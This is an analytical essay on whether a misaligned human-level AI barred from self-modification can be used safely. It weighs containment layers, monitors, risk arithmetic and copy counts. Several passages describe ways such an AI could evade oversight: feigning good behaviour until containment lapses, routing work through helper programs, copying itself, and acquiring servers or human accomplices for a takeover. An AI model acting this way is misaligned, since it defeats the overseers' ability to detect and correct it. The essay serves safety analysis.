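# Can human-level AI be used safely if it is prevented from modifying itself?

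## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some writers hold that people can safely use a human-level AI, even if it is misaligned, provided it cannot change itself into something stronger. A human-level AI does most intellectual work about as well as a competent professional, though it may be much better at some tasks and worse at others. It is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. These writers think people can manage the danger from the system as built, but not from the stronger system it could turn itself into.

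The 2014 forum post *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* comes close to stating the claim in this form. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. The post takes seriously the possibility that the first AGIs will arrive before anyone can reliably build safety constraints into them, and that they will be far less intelligent than exponential self-improvement requires. Containment, meaning technical and organisational limits on what an AI can read, write, run and reach, could then make them safe to interact with for a time.

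According to the post, runaway self-improvement requires an AI that can modify its own code, has the time, data and hardware to do so, and is intelligent enough to choose changes that work. Developers can restrict the first two directly by running the AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which it cannot affect the surrounding software, and by limiting its inputs and outputs. The author expects early systems to lack the required intelligence anyway, since prototypes tend to be slow, fragile and poor. On this view, the first AGI would resemble the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, more than Trinity, the first atomic bomb test.

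A human-level AI can do most intellectual work, including programming and probably a good part of AI research, so it seems developers cannot count on it being unable to improve itself. Safety therefore has to depend mostly on preventing it from doing so.

People also use the word "safe" for two different standards. The weaker standard rules out only catastrophe, meaning harm so large that people cannot contain it or recover from it, with permanent loss of human control as the extreme case. The stricter one rules out any harm, including a leaked customer database. A commenter under the 2014 post used the weaker standard when agreeing that experiments with near-human AI were "unlikely to have catastrophic consequences" if developers applied standard safety engineering, and compared AI with fire, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power. Cars meet this standard even though they kill people every day,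 because they do not threaten everyone at once and people can investigate a crash and carry on.

The claim is plausible only on the first, weaker reading, which allows that a restricted system will sometimes steal data or wreck a server. Such an incident refutes the stricter reading, but it counts against the weaker one only if it shows how the system could do something much worse.

### A coding agent that maintains its own software

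Suppose a firm uses a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs on its own for hours at a time. The agent fixes faults in the firm's billing software. It also maintains the software that runs the agent, because that is code too and the agent costs less than the firm's other programmers.

Several parts of this arrangement can change. The agent's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the underlying model responds. The scaffold around the model consists of its instructions, tools and permissions, and the code that runs it as an agent. Stored memory is the notes the agent keeps from one job to the next. If the agent helps to design, train or test the AI that the firm will use next year, for example by writing tests for it, that later AI is its successor. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models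 achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

Self-modification is any change that the AI's own actions bring about in its weights, scaffold or stored memory, or in the system that replaces it. The agent modifies itself when it edits the program that launches it, even if the edit makes it slower, but not when it repairs the billing software. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the AI or its successor more capable, such as an edit to the launch program that lets the agent finish more jobs correctly. Recursive self-improvement also requires each improved version to be better at making the next improvement. The agent with the better launch program would have to find better edits than its earlier version could, and the agent that resulted from those edits would have to find better ones still.

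*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reserves "self-modification" for changes that bring no improvement, such as a virus disguising its own code. The wider meaning, which includes improvements, suits this question better. A firm that wants to prevent improvement has to watch every change because it cannot always tell beforehand which ones will help.

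Yampolskiy also gives a good example of self-improvement that soon stops. A program that makes other programs run faster can be applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program has become faster, but no better at finding improvements. The same is true of a system that adds hardware, such as more memory of the kind it already has. It may perform better, but it is no better at improving itself. For that, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

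A recent experiment shows the same gap in a model that edited its own weights. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model access to its 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could edit the weights, run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then submit or withdraw the edit. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another and the self-improvement was not recursive. The experiment tested only one model family and only maths, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

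*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. Existing studies do not establish that self-improvement can be unrestricted or reliably accelerate. AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. According to the Los Angeles Times, some apply it whenever an AI gives feedback on improving a model, while others mean an AI that does the whole job without people. Two companies can therefore disagree about whether the same work is recursive self-improvement.

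The claim concerns a fixed system, meaning an AI that cannot bring about changes to itself or its successor without human approval. The coding agent may still draft a change to its own launcher, as long as an engineer decides whether the change goes in. Fan and colleagues ask for much the same arrangement in their preprint, with a person approving every model that a model has made. It is harder to say how closely the engineer must read the change for the approval to mean anything. In the essay *Iron Makes Iron*, published in November 2026, an OpenAI employee asks that people control the development of AI "not just in name but in actual fact". An engineer who approves two hundred of the agent's edits in a morning may have control only in name.

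### Good's argument

The idea that self-modification is the dangerous step goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected this to lead to an explosive development in science.

The better-known version came three years later in an essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion" that left human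 intelligence far behind. Good welcomed the prospect and opened the essay by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Later writers tried to fill a gap in the argument. A machine that is better than its designers might still find the next step harder than they found the last one. The explosion continues only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design further machines. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, and Yampolskiy observes that Chalmers's own version of the argument assumes it.

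Good's machine also starts well above human level at everything, so his argument does not directly apply to a human-level AI. Later writers extended the argument to human-level AI by changing the starting point. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attribute to Good the proposal that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter". Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, then place the threshold at roughly the human level. They reason that an AI at that level would seek to improve itself or build a better generation, because more intelligence helps with almost any aim. It could add hardware, and it could continue the work on its software where the human engineers had left off, since engineers of human ability had brought it that far.

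On this view, a human-level AI is one more intelligent agent in a world full of them, and it becomes dangerous only by improving itself beyond that level. If it is prevented from modifying itself, it stays at a level people can deal with.

In both of Good's versions, however, the machine designs another machine, and in the earlier one it does so because people ask it to. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* likewise describes an agent that creates a successor. A rule against an AI rewriting its own code would not stop it from designing a successor, which is the reason for counting changes to a successor as self-modification. Counting them also makes it less clear what "self" means. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the word refers to, and Yampolskiy had already noted that if most of the source code changes from one generation to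 the next, the code cannot be what makes them the same system.

### The five premises

With the terms in place, the claim comes apart into five assumptions. It needs all of them.

1. A human-level system that stays as it is cannot overpower the people and institutions limiting it. From this comes the conclusion that people can stop whatever a fixed system does wrong and recover from it. If the premise is false, a catastrophe requires no self-modification at all, and the restriction guards against the wrong thing.

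2. The system would gain that power chiefly by modifying itself. This is the reason for choosing self-modification as the thing to forbid. Without it, the restriction closes one road to power and leaves others open: money, human accomplices, stolen computing time.

3. Developers can prevent self-modification. This premise turns the fixed system from a thought experiment into something a firm can actually run. If it fails, the first two premises may both be true of a machine that nobody knows how to build, or how to keep in that condition.

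4. The fixed system still does enough valuable work. The claim is that people can use human-level AI, and this premise supplies the use. Without it the restriction may work perfectly and nobody has a reason to switch the system on.

5. Developers who could gain by dropping the restriction keep to it. Here the conclusion passes from what one careful developer could do to what happens in the world. If the premise fails, safe use remains possible in some places and for some time, while less restricted systems appear elsewhere.

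The first premise has some support even from writers who are pessimistic about the long run. Yampolskiy and Fox allow that law, trade and other familiar constraints may be enough while AIs have near-human intelligence, perhaps with humanlike motives. They deny that this would last, because an AI far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment. But "near-human" describes a single mind. A coding agent that starts a thousand copies of itself has arguably not changed its weights, scaffold or memory, so a ban on self-modification might not cover it. The first two premises also have to hold for a thousand tireless professionals who share one set of aims, which doesn't follow from their holding for one.

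Developers can try to prevent self-modification and still fail. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* discusses a related design, a very powerful AI that runs on algorithms its builders understand and does not extensively modify itself. The article points out that people cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators out of the materials around them because they did not always think in the way they wanted to. An AI might get around its limits in a similar way. The coding agent with no access to its own launcher could still write a helper program that does part of its thinking, and people might not recognize that program as part of the agent. According to Arbital, constant supervision would catch most such cases, but some might slip through.

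The later premises are in tension with the earlier ones. A developer can always make prevention more certain by restricting the AI further, and the 2014 post suggests that perhaps no data should leave the system while it runs. An AI under that rule could do little useful work on billing software. Each added restriction makes the third premise more plausible but the fourth less so. It also weakens the fifth, since the less the restricted system can do, the more a rival gains by loosening the rules. Arbital concedes that nobody knows whether an AI without self-improvement could be the first to reach a decisive level of capability.

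The main opponents of the claim dispute different premises. Some reject the first because they think a human-level system is too dangerous even if it never changes. Others challenge the third because they think developers cannot separate self-modification from the ordinary work of building AI. Another view is that an AI might itself avoid self-improvement, because a stronger successor might not share its aims. If so, prevention would be easier than it looks.

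Companies face these decisions in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is OpenAI's first external release to meet the company's own High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. At the end of November, unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind credits recent progress partly to recursive self-improvement and says that Google will not give up human supervision entirely.

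## The case for using a human-level system that cannot change itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) best known for warning about self-improving AI, also described one of the main alternatives to it. In his Arbital article on the "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent, he imagines builders who get their advantage from scale, by running known algorithms on a computing cluster like Google's or Amazon's. The resulting system can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while people constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

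Yudkowsky expects large classes of safety problems to become much simpler in this scenario. One is reflective stability, the question of whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep the properties its builders gave it, such as a willingness to be switched off. Another is ontology identification, finding the parts of an AI's internal picture of the world that correspond to the things people care about. If a medical AI could reorganise its own thinking, its builders would have to find where it represents "the patient" again each time it did so. Limiting dangerous capabilities also becomes easier, because a test of what the AI can do stays valid for longer if the AI can't change itself.

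He does not rely on the scenario, though, and MIRI does not restrict its research to such designs. One reason, according to Arbital, is that nobody knows how much capability builders would lose by forbidding self-improvement. According to a reply in the discussion under the article, the scenario matters if a large organisation, perhaps with better algorithms than its rivals, can keep up with a medium-sized organisation that uses AI-designed algorithms without using them itself. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects in the same discussion that self-modification is not meaningfully different from AI systems designing AI, which would undermine the category.

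Today's large models fit only part of the description. Engineers understand the training algorithm, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors. According to the same reply, this could be called a network improving itself, but the algorithm doesn't change so much that people lose track of what is going on. But Yudkowsky's scenario also assumes that builders can read the AI's representations well enough to monitor its thoughts, which is much harder with a network whose knowledge is spread over billions of weights. Builders can keep such a model fixed, but they don't understand it as fully as the scenario assumes.

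### A period for experiments

*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* adds a reason to expect several years in which such systems exist and nothing stronger does. It argues that early systems will lack the intelligence for runaway improvement, partly because AGI is likely to come from a huge, well-funded project and not from someone's basement. To improve on that project's work, an AI would have to outdo all the people and hardware that went into it, and also break the security measures that the project had developed alongside the AI.

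A commenter compares the project to a beehive trying to build an artificial bee. The first artificial bee is far less intelligent than the hive, so it can add little to the hive's work. This is a good argument against a sudden jump by a single early system, but it is weaker if the hive can copy the artificial bee a million times for the price of electricity.

The author wants to use this period for experiments. Developers could set honeypots, which are bait that only a malevolent system would take. They could also test how well they can read an AI's thoughts and how badly self-modification damages the constraints they have imposed. A failsafe would freeze all computation if too much code changed too fast. The author also mentions economically valuable work, but declines to speculate about what happens once people want to use these AIs for something. The post therefore makes a better case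 for studying restricted systems than for depending on them.

One commenter doubted that developers could hold a system at human level. He thought the only feasible route to human-level AI, short of copying a brain, was probably a program that starts out below human level and improves itself. Self-modification would then be inherent to the program, and nobody could turn it off at a convenient moment. The author answered that developers could let some numerical parameters change and lock everything else. AI has since developed more as the author expected. Engineers run a training process that sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

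Another commenter pointed out that sandbox tests are informative only if the AI doesn't know it is in a sandbox, since an AI with bad aims would behave well until someone let it out. Someone dismissed this in a reply, arguing that only a superintelligent AI could keep up the pretence. That seems too optimistic, since the cyclist Lance Armstrong needed only human intelligence to look unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. Holden Karnofsky calls the difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. Tests of the containment are more reliable, because whether an alarm goes off when code changes doesn't depend on what the AI is pretending.

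### Using limited systems to make the next ones safe

AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed using restricted systems to help develop more powerful AI safely, which would make them worth building. His post *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compares this to building a stone arch. A half-built arch falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. In Omohundro's strategy, people first build limited systems that they can prove safe. They then use these to model human values and forms of governance, and to construct proofs that more powerful and less limited successors are safe too. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the journal paper behind the post, aims for "a high confidence of safety at each stage of development".

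The proofs matter because people would not have to trust the system that produced them. Finding a proof can take great skill, but a small, well-understood program can check it mechanically. A human-level AI could therefore help design its successor even if its aims were unknown. A fixed system allows this kind of self-modification, in which people decide at each stage whether to continue.

Omohundro's slides for Self-Aware Systems, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), list the properties he wanted to prove about the first systems. Such a system would use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions and limit its self-improvement to specified types. Any computation it started would have to obey the same rules, so it could not hand forbidden work to a helper program. The main weakness, which Omohundro acknowledged, is that a proof applies to a formal model of the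 computer and is only as good as that model. He noted that engineers had not designed the hardware of the time for accurate modelling, so one task for the first system would be to design better hardware for the second.

A commenter under the 2014 post argued more bluntly that, in his experience of engineering, designs called provably safe typically aren't, because a physical system always has some aspect that the theory left out. He preferred careful experiments, redundancy and measures to limit the damage. Another commenter replied that humanity can survive a car crash but perhaps not an AI accident. He gave the example of physicists who showed on paper, before the first nuclear test, that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The first commenter answered that the physicists could do this only because they already had working designs and results from smaller experiments. Both are right about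 that history, and it suggests that Omohundro's first stage would need experiments on weaker systems as well as proofs.

Omohundro later returned to the idea in a paper with the physicist Max Tegmark. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, the paper postpones hard requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and starts with ones that people can specify exactly, such as provable cybersecurity and secure critical infrastructure. This plan is more modest and practical than the 2013 one. It could also help contain an AI, since a system that cannot break the software around it has fewer ways to escape.

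Karnofsky's version of the case doesn't rely on proofs. He hopes that developers can make AI systems safe by limiting them in various ways and still get important work out of them. Some of these limits apply to the AI's aims. In Cold Takes, he contrasts an AI trained to write the code that a particular human would write with one trained to write whatever code achieves a goal. The second is much freer to use methods that nobody expected. Other systems might have goals that extend only a few hours ahead, or have extensive knowledge of alignment research but too little knowledge of human psychology to manipulate anyone. Developers could combine these limits with a ban on self-modification, which doesn't itself restrict the AI's aims or knowledge.

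The limited systems would then do a lot of research on how to make less limited ones safe. They might also produce convincing demonstrations of the dangers and patch security holes before a dangerous AI could exploit them. Karnofsky notes that a system able to do this work could probably also do research on making AI more powerful, so the plan works only if developers put the safety research first. He also guesses that in a competitive world the unlimited systems will eventually be more useful.

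Joe Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* calls the range of capability that such plans depend on the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". Systems in this range are capable enough to help a great deal with safety, but not to disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith is unsure that developers will be able to benefit from such a range, and especially unsure that they could do so for long.

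### The reactor analogy

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, makes the most detailed case for using a human-level system that cannot change itself. He starts from Yudkowsky's comparison between self-improvement and a nuclear chain reaction, and observes that engineers run a power station by keeping the reaction at a steady level where an explosion cannot begin, rather than by containing explosions. Some neutrons in a reactor appear after a delay, and if the reaction depends on them, it changes slowly enough for people to control. Turchin's equivalent is an AI that works slowly, rather like a library, and helps people solve problems without being able to outsmart them quickly.

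Turchin's containment has four levels, modelled on a nuclear plant. First, the AI's design should make failures mild, as low-enriched uranium does in a reactor. Second, monitors should detect a runaway process early and shut it down. The third level is isolation from the outside world, like the concrete building around the reactor, and the fourth is emergency measures outside the plant. Turchin relies most on stopping the process early. He writes that if people really need the isolation, they have most likely already failed, and he gives it roughly a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

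Turchin thinks early detection can work against a human-level system. An AI trying to improve itself in secret has to find changes that it can invent without superintelligence and that an observer won't notice. These requirements conflict because the most effective methods involve building and testing a copy of the AI. Even a model of itself would more than double the computation the AI uses, and a meter would show the increase. The AI also has to decide to hide its plans before it can start hiding them, so the decision may be visible for a short period. Turchin admits that most current neural networks are too opaque for anyone to read such a decision directly, and that the period might last a millisecond.

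From this he infers that there is a safe operation threshold, a level at which an AI is useful but cannot break its containment from inside. He puts the safe level at around ten humans working together and considers anything above a thousand unsafe. He calls the lower figure a "rather intuitive bet", based on how many people a boss usually manages in a small organisation. The threshold also has to account for the number of copies, since a thousand copies of a human-level agent might reach the upper figure.

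Turchin also acknowledges limits to the analogy. Radioactive contamination weakens with distance and time, while an escaped AI gains resources. He adds that an AI that never improves could still be a global danger if someone used it as a weapon, for example to design viruses. An AI could also search for gaps in its containment, which neutrons don't do, and this difference affects his calculation.

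### How many uses are safe

Turchin starts from the idea that people may not need many answers from a powerful AI. Suppose they ask it 1,000 questions, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. The chance that all 1,000 go well is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Turchin concludes that people do not need perfect safety if they use the AI a limited number of times.

If p is the chance of disaster per use and n is the number of uses, the chance of no disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), so it depends almost entirely on the product pn.

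| Chance of disaster per use | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses | 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% chance of none | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

At Turchin's rate of about 1 in 10,000 per use, the chance of a disaster reaches 50% after about 7,000 uses. After a million uses, the chance of having avoided one is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A 90% chance of avoiding disaster over a million uses would require a rate of about 1 in 10 million per use, a thousand times lower than Turchin's.

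A million uses is not many for a commercial product. A firm that gives its coding agent 1,000 jobs a day reaches a million in less than three years, and a hundred such firms reach it in ten days. Turchin would avoid this by saving the powerful AI for rare occasions. People could ask it once to write a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, then run that program as often as they like. This fits poorly with his advice not to use the AI as a programmer, because an AI that can write code is closer to being able to improve itself. The calculation supports a much more restricted use than the one firms are interested in.

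A developer could not establish by testing alone that the disaster rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a disaster. But if the rate is 1 in 10,000, that many trials would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one, unless the tests are safer than real use.

The estimate therefore has to come from the separate parts of the containment. If four layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail one time in 10,000. Turchin also gives a more pessimistic example with about 30 measures, each of which fails 90% of the time. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, which is low for such poor measures but still far above 1 in 10,000. If 4% is the chance that containment fails when the AI tries to escape, the overall failure rate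 is 1 in 10,000 or lower only if the AI tries in no more than about one in 420 uses.

### Whether the uses are independent

Multiplying the chances in this way treats each use as independent, but every use runs the same weights, usually inside the same containment, so a flaw present on the first day is present on every later day.

Shared flaws can make a long series of uses less dangerous than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is bad, with a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it is good, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The average disaster rate is still about 1 in 10,000. But the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a disaster is about 94%, and the chance of getting through a million is about 81% instead of practically zero, because the developer probably has the good system, which would probably get through a million uses. Use without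 a disaster is also evidence that the system is good. After 1,000 such uses, the chance that it is bad falls from 10% to about 4%.

A clean record is good evidence of safety only if a bad system fails at random, and a misaligned AI might choose its moment. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, because Lear could not tell from his daughters' behavior while he held power how they would treat him once they had it. Suppose that the containment is weak in one use out of every hundred, because someone has misconfigured a server, and that the AI acts only when it notices this and behaves perfectly the other 99 times. Over 1,000 uses it can expect ten opportunities, and the chance that none comes up is about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would then be very weak evidence that the AI is safe. Turchin suggests erasing the AI's memory between tasks, which would prevent it from pursuing a plan over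 many sessions. But in each session it could still look for a weakness and behave well if it found none.

Developers can also reduce the risk by reacting to failed escape attempts. Suppose again that containment stops all but 4% of escape attempts, and that the developer notices each attempt it stops. If the developer shuts the system down for good after the first one, the total chance of disaster is no more than about 4%, however many uses were planned. If the developer instead patches the hole and restarts the system each time, and the patches don't improve the odds, the chance of disaster passes 50% after 17 attempts. The claim therefore depends a good deal on what developers do after a near miss, which Turchin's calculation leaves out.

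Another reason to doubt that the layers are independent is that an agent powerful enough to pass one barrier may be powerful enough to pass them all, or may find a way around them. Turchin mentions that Yudkowsky objects to multiplying many small probabilities in this way, possibly for this reason. The problem is smaller with a human-level system than with a superintelligence, but it remains, because a human-level system could also get past every barrier by exploiting a weakness they share.

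### Constraints and the capability needed for takeover

The same disagreement about barriers came up in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022) described a pattern in discussions of AI risk. Someone proposes a goal for an AI, and someone else finds a way for the AI to fulfil it and kill everyone. The first person adds a constraint, the second finds a loophole, and after a few rounds both conclude that the task is hopeless. They are assuming that the chance of a takeover stays high no matter how many constraints people add. If each round lowers it, say from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, adding constraints is a form of debugging and people should continue.

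The argument is that constraints can greatly raise the level of capability an AI needs to take over the world. More capable AIs are harder to build, so the early ones will probably fall below that higher level. titotal's example is an AI that must make at most a million paperclips for under $10,000 within a year, without causing anyone's death or shortening the lives of any group of people by more than ten years. The deadline rules out a plan to hide for 20 years while gaining strength, and the rule about deaths rules out most ways of subjugating people, because some people would die in the process.

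These constraints are part of the goal that developers give the AI, and titotal says that getting an AI to adopt the goal is a separate problem. A misaligned AI has not fully adopted it. The claim about fixed systems therefore needs constraints imposed from outside, such as permissions, monitoring, and a deadline that people enforce by switching the machine off. The argument also works with these constraints. They raise Y, but an AI that starts below Y might still improve until it passes it. If the AI cannot improve itself, it stays below Y until its developers replace it with something stronger.

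A commenter called Lumpyproletariat made the best objection, which is that constraints are not independent. If attackers have an even chance of getting through a wall of red bricks, adding a wall of blue bricks does not reduce the chance to 25%, because whatever gets them through the first wall also gets them through the second. Similarly, adding constraints cannot make an AI arbitrarily safe, because people think of all the constraints, and a method that has not occurred to people may get past them all.

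titotal replied that one can make the invasion as hard as one likes by requiring the attackers to finish it in one second. And developers are in a better position than the French were, because they build the AI and have access to its "brain". The first reply is correct, but it shifts the argument from adding many constraints to choosing a few severe ones. The second depends on how well developers can read what they have built, which is still limited. They can always stop or retrain a model, though, and no defender of France could do that to an invading army.

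Severe constraints also make an AI less useful. An AI with only one second to act cannot conquer France or repair billing software. Another commenter, Mauricio, argued that an AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning, which is nearly all that some future uses of AI involve. titotal answered that every application will have at least some constraints that greatly reduce the risk, because taking over the world involves many steps, such as disabling armies, that have nothing to do with making paperclips. This answer is convincing for the coding agent, which can repair billing software without renting servers, writing to strangers or editing the program that launches it. It is less convincing if the firm wants the agent to find security holes or do AI research, because that work requires the dangerous skill itself.

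## The case that such a system is already too dangerous

The constraints on the coding agent were designed for a single agent. But because an AI is software, a firm that can run one copy can usually run many more. People who reject the first premise, that a fixed human-level system cannot overpower those who limit it, mostly start from the fact that an AI, unlike a human professional, can be copied. Even if the AI never becomes more intelligent, its copies can work day and night, think faster than people, and begin with everything the original knows.

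Holden Karnofsky made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He assumes AIs that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could succeed because they could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge, growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

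### How many copies could run

Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it for a short time, so the computing power used for training can run a great many copies afterwards. Computation is measured here in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky adapts his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra and supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036:

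- Training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, about ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a tenth of the report's central estimate.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky rounds the number of copies to 300 million, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

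| Inputs | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Running costs ten times more | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Running costs ten times less | 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion |
| Training takes ten times more | 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion |
| Training takes ten times less | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| Both errors reduce the number | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

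Only the ratio of the two inputs matters, so if both are ten times too low, the answer stays the same. The number of copies running at once also depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion. Karnofsky treats his figure as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

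### What later work says about the inputs

In 2025, nobody had hardware on this scale. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that the computers OpenAI used to run its models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so they would have needed about 270 years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. If human-level AI arrives with a much smaller training run than Karnofsky assumed, there will be fewer copies at first.

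Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how many human workers GPT-5 is equivalent to by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It estimates that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day. At the speed of human thought, that would take about 80 million people working eight hours a day. But GPT-5 used many more tokens on programming tasks than this comparison assumes, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only the tasks that AI could already do.

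Dividing the same hardware by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ would give a little over a million. The choice of method alone can therefore change the answer by more than a factor of ten. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review that also tries several of its own methods, gives a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, with most methods producing results towards the higher end.

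*Counting AGIs* considers tripling its figures because computers don't stop after eight hours. It does not raise them further for speed, since a copy that does ten times as much work also uses ten times as much computing power. But speed still matters for supervision. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that such systems might work 10 to 100 times faster than people. At the upper end, an agent would do two and a half 40-hour weeks of work during a supervisor's one-hour lunch break.

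The most serious challenge to Karnofsky's inputs is the cost of running a copy. Some newer models get better results by computing for longer before they answer. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, notes that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on one reasoning test. It argues that Karnofsky's scenario is "much less plausible" if the first human-level AIs are that expensive. It predicts that the best models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, which would reduce his 300 million copies to 300,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise conclude that the first human-level systems would have less impact or cost more, if developers use the extra computation to serve users.

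This probably delays the danger more than it removes it. A commenter under the January 2025 post replied that developers can train a new model on the expensive model's answers, so that it learns to produce them at lower cost. According to the post, running costs were falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate they would fall by a factor of 1,000 in three years. By late 2025, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 could do the kind of debugging job that might earn an engineer $50 to $100 for $1 to $10.

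### Why a ban on self-modification leaves copying alone

A coding agent that starts a copy of itself hasn't changed, and the copy isn't a successor, because nobody has designed or trained a new system. An alarm triggered by changes to the agent's files wouldn't go off. In a passage about the stability of an AI's goals, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), Yudkowsky likewise listed an AI reproducing onto new hardware separately from an AI modifying itself on its existing hardware.

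More often, people would start the copies, because developers sell them. A developer could run 300 million copies without breaking the ban on self-modification.

The ban limits how copies share what they learn. If one copy discovers a weakness in the firm's network and writes it into a memory that all the others use, the system has modified itself. Under the rule for fixed systems, a person would have to approve that change. Copies could still send each other messages while they work, and they all start with the same knowledge from training.

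*Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", in which AI stays at about human level for years, perhaps because research stalls, governments impose a pause, or companies avoid recursive self-improvement. This is very similar to a world in which AI is prevented from modifying itself. The number of copies then largely determines how much AI changes society. A hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

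Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that most causes of a coldsnap would not prevent an AI from escaping and reproducing. The authors answered that a barely general AI is at least less likely to escape than a superintelligent one. That seems right, but it means the first premise depends on how well the containment works.

### From many copies to a takeover

People can still switch off a large population of AIs, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or exploit security holes to use a company's servers while making them appear to do ordinary work. From there, they could make money, recruit more allies and develop weapons.

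The estimate of 300 million copies lends little support to this step. If all of them run in a few data centres, cutting the power stops them all. The number of copies matters more once people depend on them, which Karnofsky expects to happen by default. By then, AIs would be working throughout the economy, perhaps operating robots and military drones, and would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. He compares this to a revolution, in which people can suddenly start fighting. The argument is much more convincing for an economy full of AIs than for a laboratory with one cluster.

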